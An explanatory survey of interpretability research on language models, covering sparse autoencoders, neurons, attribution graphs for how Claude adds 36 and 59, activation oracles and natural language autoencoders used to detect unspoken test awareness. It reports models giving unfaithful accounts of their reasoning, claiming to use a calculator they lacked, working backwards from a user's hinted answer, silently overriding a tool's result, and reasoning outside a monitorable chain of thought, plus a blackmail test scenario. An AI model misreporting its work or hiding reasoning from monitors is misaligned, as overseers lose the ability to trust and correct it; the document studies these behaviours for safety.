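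*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) questions whether SAEs find a model's real units. A larger dictionary contained features that a smaller one had missed, so the smaller one was incomplete. The larger dictionary's features were not basic units either. When the researchers trained a second SAE on the directions of the first, a feature for Einstein split into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If every dictionary size gives a different list of features, an analyst has to choose the level of detail.

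The Google DeepMind interpretability team had also published negative results for SAEs. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes the team's move that year from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on safety problems and measuring progress with experiments.

Defenders of SAEs mostly accept the comparisons but dispute what they imply. In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (2025), Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that the negative results concern tasks where researchers have already chosen the concept. A supervised probe has an advantage there because it learns from labelled examples of that concept. The line-breaking study supports this reply, since probes failed until researchers had learned from the features what to look for. The study also partly answers the worry about canonical units, because dictionaries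 of different sizes divided the character count into very similar ranges, although some features split further according to the line width. But this case is unusually tidy, and the "Einstein" example may be more typical.

Anthropic uses SAEs in this exploratory way, according to Der, Kamath and Thompson in the June 2026 *Circuits Updates*. When researchers find a transcript of worrying behaviour, they look for its important features, which may reflect a more general tendency such as awareness of being tested. They can then use these features as probes on other transcripts. But even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, and many concern only syntax or particular words. To reduce this clutter, Der and colleagues trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation. In 77% of comparisons, a language model judged that the averaged features described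 a turn more completely than ordinary features did. The same judge picked the right turn from ten candidates 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% of the time with the ordinary ones, which preserve more of the exact wording.

Choosing features more carefully may also improve steering. In the May issue, Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the model predict whether it will steer behaviour. A label that describes only what activates a feature omits these connections.

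### The case for returning to neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs largely because so many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an early attempt to label the 307,000 neurons of a GPT-2 model automatically. GPT-4 wrote the explanations, which accounted for more than half of the variance for only 5,203 neurons (1.7%).

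In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the field had misread this evidence. He had helped produce some of the original findings. In one, from 2019, a car detector in the image network InceptionV1 seemed to feed into several dog neurons. He and his colleague Chris Olah thought the network was storing the car signal in those neurons for later neurons to recover, which would be a case of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later neuron recovers it.

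He also retrained InceptionV1 at the same size and on the same data, but with architectural improvements that other researchers had developed to help deep networks learn. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original were easy to interpret, while in the new version 99% to 100% were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated concepts the most, as they should have if networks do this when they run out of neurons.

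In an essay he calls a working hypothesis, Cammarata attributes most apparent polysemanticity in language models to the way neurons grow during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it had unrelated jobs. In the language model Qwen3-32B, he counted each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% have two related ones. These preliminary estimates depend on which weak activations the analyst ignores and what counts as one job.

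His colleagues followed it with more controlled tests in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which sends each token through only some of its MLP blocks, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in these experts raised the loss by only 2.9%. AI agents then wrote a description of each neuron, and a judge model used it to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison because it rarely resembles what a specialised neuron responds to. In a more demanding test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values a model predicted from its description. This undid 73% of the repairable damage caused by removing the neuron.

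inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the number needed rose about twentyfold. The number is what matters to someone who has to read through the neurons behind a prediction, so larger models are harder to explain in this respect even if each neuron is clear.

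Two posts from the Anthropic Fellows Program examine what neurons add to the residual stream rather than what activates them. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that responds both to John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and to the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" in both cases, though it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, and that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent related concepts.

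Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether neurons are useful without extra training. They chose neurons by reading what activates them and what they contribute. These neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped show that most of the tested methods for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge seem to hide it instead of removing it.

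These results weaken the argument that researchers must train a dictionary before they can study a language model, but they do less to settle whether superposition exists. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports clear examples in language models of both neurons with a single meaning and features spread over several neurons in superposition. Superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons, so a network could still rely on it even if each of its MLP neurons had one clear function. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that outside researchers also can't tell whether the findings extend to the leading companies' models, whose architectures are unpublished.

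Line breaking would be hard to explain with neurons alone. Attention heads build up the character count and compare it with the line width, and both quantities lie on curves in the residual stream. A complete list of what the MLP neurons do would leave out these steps. The list might still explain the last step, in which the model compares the space left with the length of "aluminum", but Gurnee and colleagues described that step with features and did not look for the neurons behind it.

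## Attribution graphs and self-explanation when Claude adds 36 and 59

An attribution graph shows, for one prompt, which features influenced which others as a model produced a particular token. Researchers at Anthropic used these graphs to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, then asked the model how it got the answer. The model described the method taught in schools, adding the last digits and carrying the one, but the graph showed that it had used a different method.

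### Building the graph

Knowing which features are active at each layer does not reveal how one layer's features produce the next layer's. Their effects pass through MLPs, whose nonlinear functions make it hard to say how much each feature contributed. A transcoder gets round this by imitating the MLP itself. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

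$$a^\ell = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^\ell\, x^\ell) \qquad \hat{y}^\ell = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^\ell$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^\ell$ is the approximation of the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets a value to zero unless it exceeds the feature's threshold. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token.

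Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs produces a replacement model. For a small 18-layer research model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of test prompts. The researchers left out prompts where the original was very confident, because easy tokens would have inflated the figure.

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to a particular answer. For each prompt they study, the researchers therefore make three corrections:

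1. They fix the attention weights at the values from the original model.
2. They fix the scaling factors in the normalisation steps in the same way.
3. They add back the difference between each real MLP output and its imitation. These differences appear in the graph as error nodes, which influence later nodes but have no inputs and no interpretation.

By construction, the corrected model gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

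With attention and normalisation fixed, one feature's direct effect on another is just a multiplication:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

The source feature's activation is $a_s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all the direct routes from it to the target. For example, a feature with an activation of 2 and a weight of 1.5 to a later feature contributes 3 to that feature's input. If another feature contributes −1 and an error node contributes 0.5, the total input is 2.5, and the later feature is active if its threshold is below 2.5.

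Even a short prompt can produce millions of these connections. A pruning algorithm ranks the nodes by their influence on the output and keeps those that account for about 80% of it, typically a tenth of the nodes and one in 500 of the connections. The researchers then read the remaining graph and group features with similar roles by hand. *Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) introduced a public library for finding such circuits, and people can also use it through the website Neuronpedia.

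### How much of the output a graph explains

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. They ignore the signs of the connections and scale each node's inputs to add up to 1. If the matrix $A$ contains these shares, the influence of one node on another through paths of every length is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

The replacement score is the share of the output's influence that goes all the way back to tokens in the prompt, instead of starting at an error node. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that does not come from error nodes, and it gives more weight to nodes with more influence on the output:

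$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{\text{tokens } e} B_{\text{out},e} \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_t q_t\,(1 - \varepsilon_t)}{\sum_t q_t}$$

The sums in the completeness score cover the features and the output. For each node $t$, $q_t$ is the node's influence on the output (1 for the output itself), and $\varepsilon_t$ is the share of the node's input that comes from error nodes.

Suppose a token activates a feature, which activates a second feature, which promotes the output, and error nodes supply 20% of the input at each of the three steps. Completeness is 0.8, but the replacement score is $0.8^3$, or about 0.51, because the errors accumulate along the path.

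One reason to prefer cross-layer transcoders is that their graphs can have higher replacement scores. On a prompt that the model completes with "telephone", the graph from a cross-layer transcoder had a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. With an ordinary transcoder at each layer, completeness was almost the same, at 0.78, but the replacement score was 0.37. Ordinary transcoders produce longer paths because they often need a separate feature at each layer to carry the same signal. In a graph for the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", seven consecutive steps were features for Copenhagen, and the cross-layer transcoder merged them into features at the first layer.

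The shorter path is easier to read but may be less faithful to the original model. In the longer path, Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforced each other. If the original model does the same, the cross-layer graph omits this interaction.

Researchers can also build attribution graphs from the model's own neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that neurons did substantially worse on their measures than either kind of transcoder. Shone and Dunlap have since argued that neurons are easier to interpret than earlier work assumed.

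### Swapping Texas for California

A high score means a graph describes the replacement model well. Researchers test whether it also describes the original model by intervening on that model and comparing the results with the graph.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, built an attribution graph for the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". In the graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to "Austin", so the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features, which they had found by asking the same question about Oakland, Claude answered "Sacramento".

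Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, treat this check as the best available standard for testing an explanation, because it could have refuted the explanation. The original model produces the answer, although the features come from the transcoder. They add that the check reduces the dependence on the transcoder but doesn't remove it, since the experimenter is still manipulating the transcoder's features.

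Some other interventions are weaker evidence for the graph than they appear. The usual procedure sets the MLP outputs to chosen values up to a certain layer, so within those layers the direct effects of one feature on another necessarily match the graph. Only indirect effects and the final output can differ from it. The researchers also often had to push features to negative values to change an answer. If the graph had captured the whole mechanism, setting them to zero should have been enough.

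More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues removed every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. In a separate test, the replacement model's response to a change was close to the original model's after one layer, but the differences grew quickly over further layers.

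### Two paths to 95

Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answers all 10,000 sums of the form "calc: 36+59=" with numbers from 0 to 99, so the researchers could plot each feature's activity on every problem. They had previously misread some features by relying on example passages alone. For example, they thought a feature for adding 6 and 9 meant "the sum ends in 5".

The graph for 36 + 59 has two main paths:

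| Path | Detects in the input | Looks up | Concludes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | A number near 57 | Near 36 plus near 60 | The sum is near 92 |
| Last digit | A number ending in 9 | Ends in 6 plus ends in 9 | The sum ends in 5 |

An estimate near 92 and a last digit of 5 are together enough to identify the answer as 95, which is 3 away from 92, while 85, the next closest number ending in 5, is 7 away. There is also a path of intermediate precision. Almost no feature represents the complete answer until the last few layers.

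The lookup step is there because a single feature cannot detect a sum directly. Before the threshold, a feature's input is one quantity that depends on the first number plus another that depends on the second, $h(a,b) = f(a) + g(b)$. It follows that

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

A feature for "the sum is 5" would need both terms on the left to be above its threshold. But then at least one term on the right would be above it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. A feature for a single pair of digits avoids this problem. A later feature can then respond to any of the pairs that give the same last digit, such as 6 + 9 and 7 + 8.

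Interventions mostly supported the two-path account. Suppressing the features for "ends in 6" shut down the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact, including the features for a sum near 92. Claude then answered 98. The final 8 could mean that the model added the remaining 9 to itself, but it may be a coincidence, because suppressing "ends in 9" produced 91 rather than the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest. Suppressing the features for the rough sizes of the two numbers disrupted the estimate but left the last digit unchanged.

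The lookup feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. One example is predicting the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume came out in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

### Heuristics and a helix

Two other studies described addition differently. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) examined neurons in two Llama 3 models, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. They concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer that falls within a certain range or leaves a certain remainder when divided by a given number. To test this, they removed the neurons for particular heuristics, and accuracy fell more on problems where those heuristics applied.

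Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) started with how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent numbers. They found that the representations lie approximately on a helix, which combines a straight line for size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Replacing activations with their closest match on the helix preserved much of the models' accuracy. They proposed that the models add by rotating around the circles, as in the clock algorithm for modular addition.

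On the circle that repeats every 10 numbers, each step is 36°, so 36 is at 216° and 59 is at 324°. They add up to 540°, which is the same position as 180°, or 5. On the circle that repeats every 100 numbers, the sum is at 95, but neighbouring numbers are only 3.6° apart, so a little noise would leave only an estimate. The two circles therefore give the last digit and an estimate of the sum, which is roughly what the two paths in Claude give.

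Ameisen and colleagues consider their results broadly compatible with both accounts. Their features resemble Nikankin's heuristics, but the graph also shows how the features connect, including the lookup step. They also interpret the features as high- and low-precision versions of the rotations. As with the character count in the previous section, a set of features and a smooth curve can describe the same activations. However, some important features represent numbers that start with 9 or 95, which combinations of repeating waves do not describe well.

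Neither of the other studies examined Claude, so Claude could add somewhat differently from the open models. But Ameisen and colleagues found less precise versions of the same families of features in their 18-layer model, which makes it less likely that the two paths are unique to Claude.

### Where the graphs fail

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and addition is one of these successes.

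When attribution graphs miss part of a computation, the cause is often attention. The graphs include the information that attention heads move, but they treat the attention weights as fixed, so they don't show why a head attended to one word rather than another. For example, given a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt", Claude predicts "Sally". The graph attributes this to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that induction heads attend to that word because it followed "Aunt" before. Similarly, when Claude picks option B in a question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer to the letter B in the prompt, but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

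Error nodes can also hide the computation. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude for malware in a prompt with scrambled spelling and capital letters, Claude refused. They could not trace what had triggered the refusal because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes. The graphs also normally show only active features, so they miss cases where Claude responded as it did because something suppressed a feature.

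*Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) argues that graphs built from SAEs have a further weakness, because a tiny change can alter which features a TopK SAE keeps. Suppose the SAE keeps the two highest-scoring features, and P, Q and R score 5, 3 and 2.9. If an intervention lowers Q's score to 2.8, R takes Q's place, so Q's value drops from 3 to 0 and R's rises from 0 to 2.9. An attribution graph holds the selection fixed, so it would predict only that Q falls to 2.8.

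Li tested five pairs of public SAEs on small Pythia models. Removing one feature changed which features were selected at the next layer in 74% to 89% of cases. In one pair, the graph's predictions of the feature changes had a median error of 0.739, where 1 is no better than predicting no change. Updating the selection after each intervention reduced the error to 0.121.

However, the corrected graph was worse at predicting how the intervention changed the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. When features entered or left the selection, the SAE's reconstruction changed more than the model's real activation did. A graph can therefore be wrong about which features will change and still predict the output reasonably well.

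These results may not apply to Claude's transcoders, whose features don't compete for a fixed number of active slots. In an SAE without this competition, where feature values also rise smoothly from zero, features that switched on or off accounted for only 5% of the change. JumpReLU features fall between the two cases. They don't compete, because each has its own threshold, but their values jump from zero when they cross it.

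### Claude's explanation of its answer

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude to answer 36 + 59 in one word and then asked how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They also made an attribution graph for the answer in this conversation and found the same kinds of features as before, including the lookup features.

In the schoolbook method, the tens digit depends on the carry. That is hard to reconcile with Claude's estimate of about 92, which persisted when the researchers disrupted the last-digit path. The answer of 98 alone would not be enough evidence against the schoolbook method, because 9 + 9 also carries a 1. Some kind of carrying could be hidden in the error nodes, but nothing in the graph suggests that the model relies on it.

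The explanation is plausible, and it would be a good answer to someone asking how to add 36 and 59. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, but learned to add through a separate process. There is no reason to expect its explanation to match its method, and in this case the model doesn't seem to have any insight into how it adds.

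### Testing a chain of thought with hints

Claude gave this explanation after answering, so the explanation could not have affected the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer, and the model can use it when answering, so it may be more faithful, but researchers have to check this in each case.

Lindsey and colleagues compared three examples. In one, Claude needed the square root of 0.64 and wrote that the root of 64 is 8, and the graph showed that it had computed this. In another, it needed the cosine of 23,423 and claimed to have used a calculator, which it did not have. The graph showed no sign of a calculation.

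In the third example, Claude had to find the same cosine and multiply it by 5, but the user said they had worked out the answer by hand and got 4. Claude wrote that the cosine was 0.8. According to the graph, it had divided the user's 4 by 5 to get a value that would produce the suggested answer. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the response away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the chain of thought consistently ended at the new one. Claude always worked out the square root correctly, even when the user suggested a wrong answer.

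Planting a hint also works without access to a model's activations. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked models the same questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switches to the hinted answer, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another test, researchers cut a chain of thought short or insert mistakes into it. Šekrst and Geld note that the answer often stays the same, which suggests it did not depend on the written steps.

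The hint test detects only influences that the researchers planted, and it doesn't reveal how a model used them. An attribution graph can show that Claude worked backwards from the 4, but not why Claude attended to the suggestion, because the graph treats the attention weights as fixed.

### Reasoning that models no longer write out

A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down. But if it can solve a harder problem only by writing out the steps, people can check those steps. This protection weakens as models learn to do more of the steps internally.

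A chain of thought can become less useful without containing anything false, if the step that matters happens before the model writes anything. Signs of this appeared in 2026. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into its chain of thought. He also cites OpenAI's finding that problems are harder to detect from GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought than from GPT-5.6 Sol's.

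Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Attribution graphs can reveal steps a model leaves out, but they are too slow for routine monitoring. Even when the method works, an experienced researcher usually needs one to two hours to understand a single graph, and longer to test it.

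## Translating activations into text to find out whether Claude suspects a test

Before releasing a model, Anthropic tests it in invented situations. In one, Claude reads a company's emails and learns that an engineer called Kyle is having an affair and plans to shut Claude down. The test measures whether Claude will blackmail him. A refusal is less reassuring if Claude has recognised the situation as a test, since it might act differently in a real one. Recent models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but a model could also represent the suspicion internally without writing it down.

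Natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which turn an activation into a few short paragraphs of English, are one way to look for this unspoken test awareness. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied one to a transcript in which Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail Kyle and never mentioned a test. Its text included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me". How strongly those words suggest that Claude suspected a test depends on how the NLA produces its text.

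### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, and both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes up to about 500 tokens describing it. The reconstructor reads only that text and tries to reproduce the original activation. The reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one the activation came from, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

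Training can't start from plain copies of the model, because the verbalizer has never received an activation in place of a word and writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both copies a warm start. They cut ordinary texts off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activation from the summary.

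Reinforcement learning then replaces the summaries with a score. The verbalizer writes a text $z$ for an activation $h$, the reconstructor turns the text into $R(z)$, and the reward is higher when the two activations are closer:

$$\text{reward} = -\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

Training makes the verbalizer more likely to produce texts with higher rewards and improves the reconstructor at the same time. The reward doesn't require the text to be readable or true. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even while reconstruction improved. A penalty keeps the verbalizer close to the writing style it learned in the warm start.

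Researchers report the quality of reconstruction as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

If activations lie at an average squared distance of 0.50 from their mean and 0.15 from their reconstructions, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Always guessing the mean would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8. For the open model Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 GPUs.

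A higher FVE doesn't necessarily mean more informative text. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude models, yet it did best on four of five tests of whether the text contained information the researchers knew to be present. But differences between the models make this comparison hard to interpret.

### Activation oracles

An activation oracle also turns activations into text, but it answers a question that the researcher asks, such as "Is this statement true?" Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models for this on about a million examples with known answers. Some questions concerned the instructions a model had received, others asked for a classification, and others asked which words came just before or after the activation. The oracle receives an activation $v$ at a placeholder token, where its own state is $h$:

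$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The formula rescales $v$ to the length of $h$, so activations from different layers arrive at a consistent size.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on the Taboo task, in which a model gives hints about a secret word but never states it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method, although its training had included no activations from fine-tuned models.

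Results on ordinary models were much worse. *Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda, 2026) rated 49.4% of an oracle's answers too vague to be informative. Specific answers were often wrong. For example, while the model worked on a problem about arranging plates, the oracle's answer described the model as considering arrangements of the letters in "BANANA".

Even a correct answer may come from text inversion, in which the oracle recovers nearby words from the activation and bases its answer on them. To test for this, researchers gave a model puzzles with or without a crucial piece of information, then forced the same neutral phrase into both runs. The model's state still differed between the runs, because it had the crucial information in only one of them. The oracle gave the same verdict on whether information was missing in 53 of 54 cases.

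Some of the poor results may be due to how researchers scored the answers. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that oracles tend to answer "no" whatever the question. On a task about sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, the original oracle was right only 50% of the time. But it usually gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, so its AUC was 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Jakkli and colleagues had reported AUCs of only 0.55 to 0.60 for sycophancy, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain all of their results.

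Bauer and colleagues also trained better oracles, but these still hallucinated frequently. Repeated sampling helped. On the Taboo task, accuracy rose from 46.6% to 94.3% when they kept only answers on which at least eight of ten samples agreed, but this meant discarding four-fifths of the cases.

In *Retrieval is Enough*, Balasubramanian and Feizi (2026) question whether this kind of training adds anything beyond what a search of the data can provide. They gave an AI agent a database of 26 million activations, each stored with the text it came from. The agent looked up the activations nearest to the one under study, guessed a concept from their texts and built a probe for it. This method matched or beat both an activation oracle and an SAE at finding concepts, detecting them, steering and recovering secrets.

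Asking an oracle a question can suggest an answer, and NLAs avoid this problem because they take no question. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to an English message. If researchers had asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, a "yes" could have been a guess. The NLA texts mentioned Russian without that hint, well before the model wrote in it. This led the researchers to look for and find faulty training examples in which the prompt had been translated but the reply had not.

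NLAs can also recover secrets from models. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, subtracted an original model's activations from those of its Taboo versions and gave the difference to an NLA. The NLA's text revealed the secret word for most of the Taboo versions.

### From rabbit to mouse

One way to test an NLA's text is to edit it and see whether the model's behaviour changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 continues with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", and the NLA text at the line break mentioned a rabbit. Lindsey and colleagues had earlier used attribution graphs to find that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents possible rhymes such as "rabbit" before it starts the second line.

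The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the text, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran the original text and the edited one through the reconstructor and used the difference to steer the model at the line break:

$$\Delta = R(z_{\text{edited}}) - R(z_{\text{original}}) \qquad h' = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

With a large enough $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked about half the time, and some of the other lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat". Using the difference also reduces the effect of imperfect reconstruction, because errors common to both reconstructions cancel. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6 but worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where earlier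 work had located the planning.

The vector could have worked by making the word "mouse" more likely, whether or not the model was planning a rhyme. A second experiment is harder to explain this way. The system prompt contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA texts and added the resulting vector at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random vector, though the edit contained no number for the vector to make more likely. But the original behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

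### A calculator that returned the wrong answer

During testing, Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from its tools. In one case, a user asked it to run code for a simple sum whose answer is 491. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy.

The NLA texts suggested that the model had worked out 491 while reading the question and later used that answer instead of the tool's. An attribution graph supported this. Features for "ends in 91" were active on the original problem, and when the model wrote its answer, it attended more strongly to its own earlier result than to the tool's 492. The NLA texts also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had noticed the conflict at that point and had not planned to deceive anyone.

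*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a similar case in which Opus 4.6 silently corrected a tool's output. The Jacobian lens, which lists words that a model is ready to output, showed "hiding" before the tool returned anything and "secret" just after the wrong result. The system prompt had described tool calls as private, which is probably why "hiding" appeared so early, but someone who saw only these words might suspect a plan to deceive. The attribution graph showed where the answer came from, while the lens and the NLA showed more about how the model represented the situation.

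### Invented details

NLA texts often contain false statements. The text for the rhyming prompt quoted a line about "Wearing my white jacket", which wasn't in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used another model to extract checkable claims from NLA texts and compare them with the input. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about specific details. For a passage on Korean history, an NLA text could have the right subject but include a source or a king that the passage didn't mention.

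Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for verifying individual claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) measured how much reconstruction depends on such details. Dingeto took texts from a public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B and replaced specific claims with false alternatives, one at a time. The original texts scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect reconstruction. Only about 2% of the replacements noticeably lowered the score, though this is a lower bound because the test is not very sensitive. Paraphrasing the text also left the score largely intact, while masking its content words destroyed it. The score therefore seems to depend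 mainly on the text's general subject.

Dingeto found a more serious problem in a small artificial setting where he knew exactly what each activation contained. The verbalizer and reconstructor developed private codes in which false wording carried information that only the reconstructor trained with that verbalizer could use. With a separately trained reconstructor, the false wording lost most of its effect, while the true claims kept theirs.

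Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had looked for hidden codes in their Claude NLAs by paraphrasing the texts, reordering them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so they found little evidence of codes. However, a good paraphrase preserves false claims, so this test might miss codes like Dingeto's. Gurnee and colleagues suggest reducing the risk by training the reconstructor first and then freezing it, so that it cannot adapt to false claims in the verbalizer's text. Their version reconstructs activations considerably less well.

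Training for better reconstruction can also make the text less useful. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) trained NLAs on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps. Scores on all its tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the texts became worse at revealing how the model had solved a maths problem, even as reconstruction kept improving. A detail that matters to an auditor may contribute little to the reconstruction, so training can replace it with one that contributes more.

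Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the texts substantially more accurate, but applying this reward throughout training made them vague. The researchers also tested whether NLA texts could reveal that a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Neither further training nor their other improvements made the texts better at revealing this. This may be because identifying the hint as the cause requires knowing what the model would have done without it, and the activations may contain little information about that.

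Despite the errors, NLA texts can contain information that the model doesn't report when asked. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B identified an essay author's native language more accurately from NLA texts about its own activations than from the essay itself. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did better from the essay alone, so there was less unreported information to find in that model.

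### Measuring test awareness in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measured unspoken test awareness by choosing 50 random tokens from Claude's responses in each transcript and producing an NLA text for each token. A grading model then looked for references to a test in these texts. The hard part was separating texts that mention an evaluation from those that only describe the format of a task, such as an exam question. The grader agreed with two of the researchers on 97% of the 186 texts they graded by hand. The team counted Claude as aware in a transcript if the grader flagged any of the 50 texts. A separate grader checked whether Claude had mentioned a test aloud.

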